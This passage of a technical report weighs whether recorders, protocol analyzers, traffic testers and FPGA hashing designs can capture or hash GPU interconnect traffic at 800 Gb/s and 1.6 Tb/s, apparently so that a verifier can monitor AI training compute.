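| GL Communications | 2 × 400 Gb/s | Various sizes | Hours | 40 minutes |

Training traffic would fill the disks much more slowly because the link is mostly idle. An exchange of 19.7 GB in each direction every ten seconds averages about 32 Gb/s. At that rate, GL Communications' 240 terabytes would last 17 hours and FMADIO's 1.4 petabytes about four days.

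The disks also wear out. All three recorders could keep running by overwriting their oldest data, but drives for data centers are typically rated for one to three complete overwrites a day. GL Communications' system would overwrite its drives 36 times a day at 800 Gb/s, and 1.4 times a day with the average traffic in the example.

### Instruments for 800 Gb/s and 1.6 Tb/s links

None of these recorders accepts an 800 Gb/s link. The devices that do are protocol analyzers and traffic testers, laboratory instruments that engineers use to find faults in new network equipment. Protocol analyzers record traffic between two other devices, while traffic testers mainly generate traffic and measure what comes back.

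Teledyne LeCroy's SierraNet M1288 protocol analyzer has 128 GB of capture memory, but the company's documents differ on how well it records 800 Gb/s traffic. The product page, *SierraNet M1288 Ethernet and Fibre Channel Test Platform*, claims capture at the full rate. A footnote in the data sheet, *SierraNet M1288 Ethernet and Fibre Channel Protocol Test System*, says the analyzer may fall short of the full rate in some configurations and then reports how many frames it missed. The manual, *SierraNet M1288 Analyzer*, adds that 800 Gb/s Ethernet requires two units.

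If two units can use all of their combined 256 GB, they can hold both directions of a full 800 Gb/s link for 1.28 seconds. That is long enough for several large gradient exchanges, since the 19.7 GB exchange takes 0.2 seconds at this speed. The engineer can set the analyzer to start recording when a particular kind of frame appears, so it doesn't fill its memory with the wrong part of a training step.

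After that, recording stops until the analyzer has transferred the data. The Teledyne LeCroy data sheet lists a USB port and a 1 Gb/s Ethernet port for this. Transferring 128 GB over Ethernet takes at least 17 minutes. The analyzer can only take snapshots because it transfers data much more slowly than the link delivers it.

Snapshots may be enough for random sampling. Suppose an optical selector connects two chained analyzers to one of 256 links for 1.28 seconds, and they then spend 17 minutes uploading. They would record each link about 0.0005% of the time. Within a week, they would have about a 91% chance of recording traffic from the undeclared job in the earlier example, which sends a transfer over each of eight links every ten seconds.

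In the setup Teledyne LeCroy describes, however, a powered probe sits in the path between the two devices, and a prover might not accept that on a production link. A verifier would first have to find out whether the analyzer can work with the weak light from a passive splitter. The analyzer could be useful in a laboratory either way, because it can record the alignment markers on a link and measure the gaps between frames. This would help the verifier check whether a capture card corrects its timestamps properly.

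Traffic testers reach 1.6 Tb/s, but they can store very little. The capture buffers in VIAVI's *B3 800G 4-port and 8-port Appliances* and VIAVI's *D2 1.6T 4-port Appliance* hold at most 1.28 megabytes per port. The buffer in Keysight's *AresONE 1600GE* holds 1 megabyte, as does the one in an older 800 Gb/s tester from VIAVI. The table shows how much traffic each instrument can hold, assuming RoCE frames with 4,096 bytes of data:

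| Instrument | Link speed | Capture memory | Full-rate traffic held | Frames held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teledyne LeCroy M1288, two units | 800 Gb/s, both directions | 256 GB | 1.28 s | 62 million |
| VIAVI B2 | 800 Gb/s, one direction | 1 MB | 10 µs | 240 |
| VIAVI B3 | 800 Gb/s, one direction | 1.28 MB | 12.8 µs | 308 |
| VIAVI D2 | 1.6 Tb/s, one direction | 1.28 MB | 6.4 µs | 308 |
| Keysight AresONE | 1.6 Tb/s, one direction | 1 MB | 5 µs | 240 |

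The 1 GiB all-reduce would take about 11 milliseconds at 1.6 Tb/s, so the VIAVI instrument could store about 1/1,700 of its traffic. Engineers use these buffers to look at a few faulty frames rather than to record the traffic.

The testers are much better at counting. They measure frames and bytes on every port as the traffic arrives, which is what a verifier would need if it recorded only volume and timing. VIAVI states that it can synchronize its instruments to within 20 ns, far more precisely than byte counts require. However, the data sheets describe measuring traffic that the testers generate, so a verifier would need to check that a port can monitor traffic between other devices.

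Using them on every link would also take a lot of power. The 1.6 Tb/s instrument from VIAVI draws up to 3,100 watts for four ports. Monitoring both directions of 256 links would take 128 instruments, which could draw almost 400 kilowatts, roughly as much as the 32 GPU servers on those links. A device that only counted traffic should need far less power, because it wouldn't have to generate traffic.

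Even some of these instruments have trouble with small frames. In its first release, the VIAVI tester can't use frames shorter than 320 bytes at 1.6 Tb/s. A full 1.6 Tb/s link carries about 588 million 320-byte frames per second, almost as many as a full 400 Gb/s link carries at the minimum frame size. Keysight, however, lists 64-byte frames at the full rate.

Teledyne LeCroy announced its own 1.6 Tb/s tester in *Teledyne launches Z1608 Edun Terabit Ethernet Traffic Generator* (2025), but in autumn 2026 the company was still presenting the M1288 as its protocol analyzer alongside the Z1608. No instrument described here can record a 1.6 Tb/s link for even a millisecond.

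### Moving the data off the card

A longer recording at 800 Gb/s needs a faster connection to the server. The next generation of PCIe, Gen6, doubles the nominal speed of a 16-lane slot to 1,024 Gb/s, as Amodo Design notes. If the usable share is about the same as in Gen4, a slot should carry 800 to 880 Gb/s. That is just enough for one direction of a full 800 Gb/s link, if both the card and the server support Gen6.

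| Link | Both directions | Gen5 slots needed | Gen6 slots needed (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 800 Gb/s | 2 | 1 |
| 800 Gb/s | 1,600 Gb/s | 4 | 2 |
| 1.6 Tb/s | 3,200 Gb/s | 8 | 4 |

NVIDIA's BlueField-4, the successor to the BlueField-3, supports 800 Gb/s networking but may not be able to hash traffic at that speed. In Amodo Design's tests, memory speed limited the BlueField-3 to hashing 162 Gb/s. If the BlueField-4 works the same way, it would need about five times the memory speed that was available for hashing on the BlueField-3 to hash 800 Gb/s.

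A verifier could also divide one link among several slower cards by having a single device receive the whole link and send frames to each card in turn. Giving each card some of the fibers would not work, because the transmitter spreads every frame over all the lanes and a device needs every lane to find any frames.

That first device should also timestamp and number the frames. An ordinary switch is a poor choice for this job because it usually sends all frames from one connection to the same card and could overload that card.

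Dividing the link is easier when the operator already runs an 800 Gb/s port as two 400 Gb/s connections, because these are separate links that a verifier can tap and record individually.

If GL Communications' system performs as stated, one server could record both directions of a 400 Gb/s link. A 1.6 Tb/s link would need four servers, plus a device to divide the traffic among them. Monitoring 32 GPU servers with a total of 256 such links would therefore take 1,024 recording servers.

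Hashing the frames on the first device would make most of this unnecessary. With a 16-byte hash for each RoCE frame, one direction of a full 1.6 Tb/s link would produce only about 6 Gb/s of hashes. Even if a prover sent only the smallest frames, the hashes would total 305 Gb/s, which a single Gen5 slot could carry. The verifier would then need a chip that can receive and hash 1.6 Tb/s, and researchers disagree about how close such a chip is to being available.

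### Whether FPGAs can keep up

Cankaya's research note states that FPGAs can read headers and timestamp frames at "800G and higher", and that mid-range FPGAs can hash traffic at the same speeds, but Amodo Design calls hashing at 1.6 Tb/s "difficult right now due to limited hardware availability".

Cankaya's claim is about what the circuits in an FPGA can do, while Amodo Design's is about whether an engineer can buy the parts for a complete device. Amodo Design doesn't report a problem buying parts for 800 Gb/s, and it hasn't yet tried hashing on an FPGA. The two claims could therefore both be right at 800 Gb/s, and at 1.6 Tb/s the circuits might be feasible even if nobody sells a suitable card.

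Cankaya cites two FPGA designs for reading headers, one from 2011 that reached 686 Gb/s and one from 2018 that exceeded 1 Tb/s. These are good evidence that a circuit can read headers at those speeds, but a capture device also has to receive the signal, store the frames and pass them on. The fastest capture device Cankaya lists as a precedent runs at 400 Gb/s.

The estimate for hashing is based on the SHA-3 algorithm. One hashing circuit processes about 34 Gb/s and takes up about 5,500 logic cells, so twelve of them can hash 400 Gb/s using 13% of a $4,000 FPGA. Cankaya doesn't work this out for faster links, but scaling it up is simple. SHA-3 processes data in blocks of 136 bytes, and a 64-byte frame takes as long to hash as a full block, so small frames need more circuits if the device hashes each frame separately:

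| Link, one direction | Circuits for RoCE frames | Share of the FPGA | Circuits for the smallest frames | Share of the FPGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 12 | 13% | 20 | 21% |
| 800 Gb/s | 24 | 25% | 39 | 41% |
| 1.6 Tb/s | 48 | 51% | 77 | 81% |

By this estimate, the hashing circuits would fit on the chip even at 1.6 Tb/s. But reading headers takes another 5% to 10% of the chip at 400 Gb/s, according to Cankaya, and would take 20% to 40% at 1.6 Tb/s if it grew in proportion. Reading headers and hashing the smallest frames could together fill the chip. Very full FPGAs are also hard to run at high clock speeds.

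Complete devices suggest that the rest of the design takes up even more space. FETA's monitoring device for 400 Gb/s, which doesn't hash whole frames, already uses 66% of a large FPGA. At the same clock speed as CESNET's 400 Gb/s card, a 1.6 Tb/s design would have to move 1,024 bytes and handle about twelve of the smallest frames in each clock cycle.

Getting the signal into the chip is a bigger problem. Each input on the FPGA in Cankaya's estimate runs at up to about 33 Gb/s, but each lane of a current 800 Gb/s link runs at about 106 Gb/s, and each lane of a 1.6 Tb/s link at about 212 Gb/s. The verifier would need extra chips to convert the signal, or a newer and probably more expensive FPGA. Cankaya's low price for hashing therefore doesn't apply to a complete device for these links.

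More advanced chips come close to the necessary speed. AMD's *VIAVI Solutions Provides Data Monitoring & Testing* describes an instrument for 16-lane PCIe Gen6 connections, which carry about 1 Tb/s in each direction. VIAVI built it with AMD's Versal Premium chips, which combine an FPGA with processor cores. Although the instrument records PCIe traffic rather than Ethernet, it supports Cankaya's view that reconfigurable chips can handle such speeds.

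The 1.6 Tb/s testers from VIAVI and Keysight also show that manufacturers can build hardware that receives and measures Ethernet at that speed. However, both are finished instruments, and their data sheets describe no way for customers to add their own hashing circuits. Amodo Design's complaint about availability therefore still applies at 1.6 Tb/s. Amodo Design's planned FPGA experiment could test the hashing part of Cankaya's claim, starting at 400 Gb/s.
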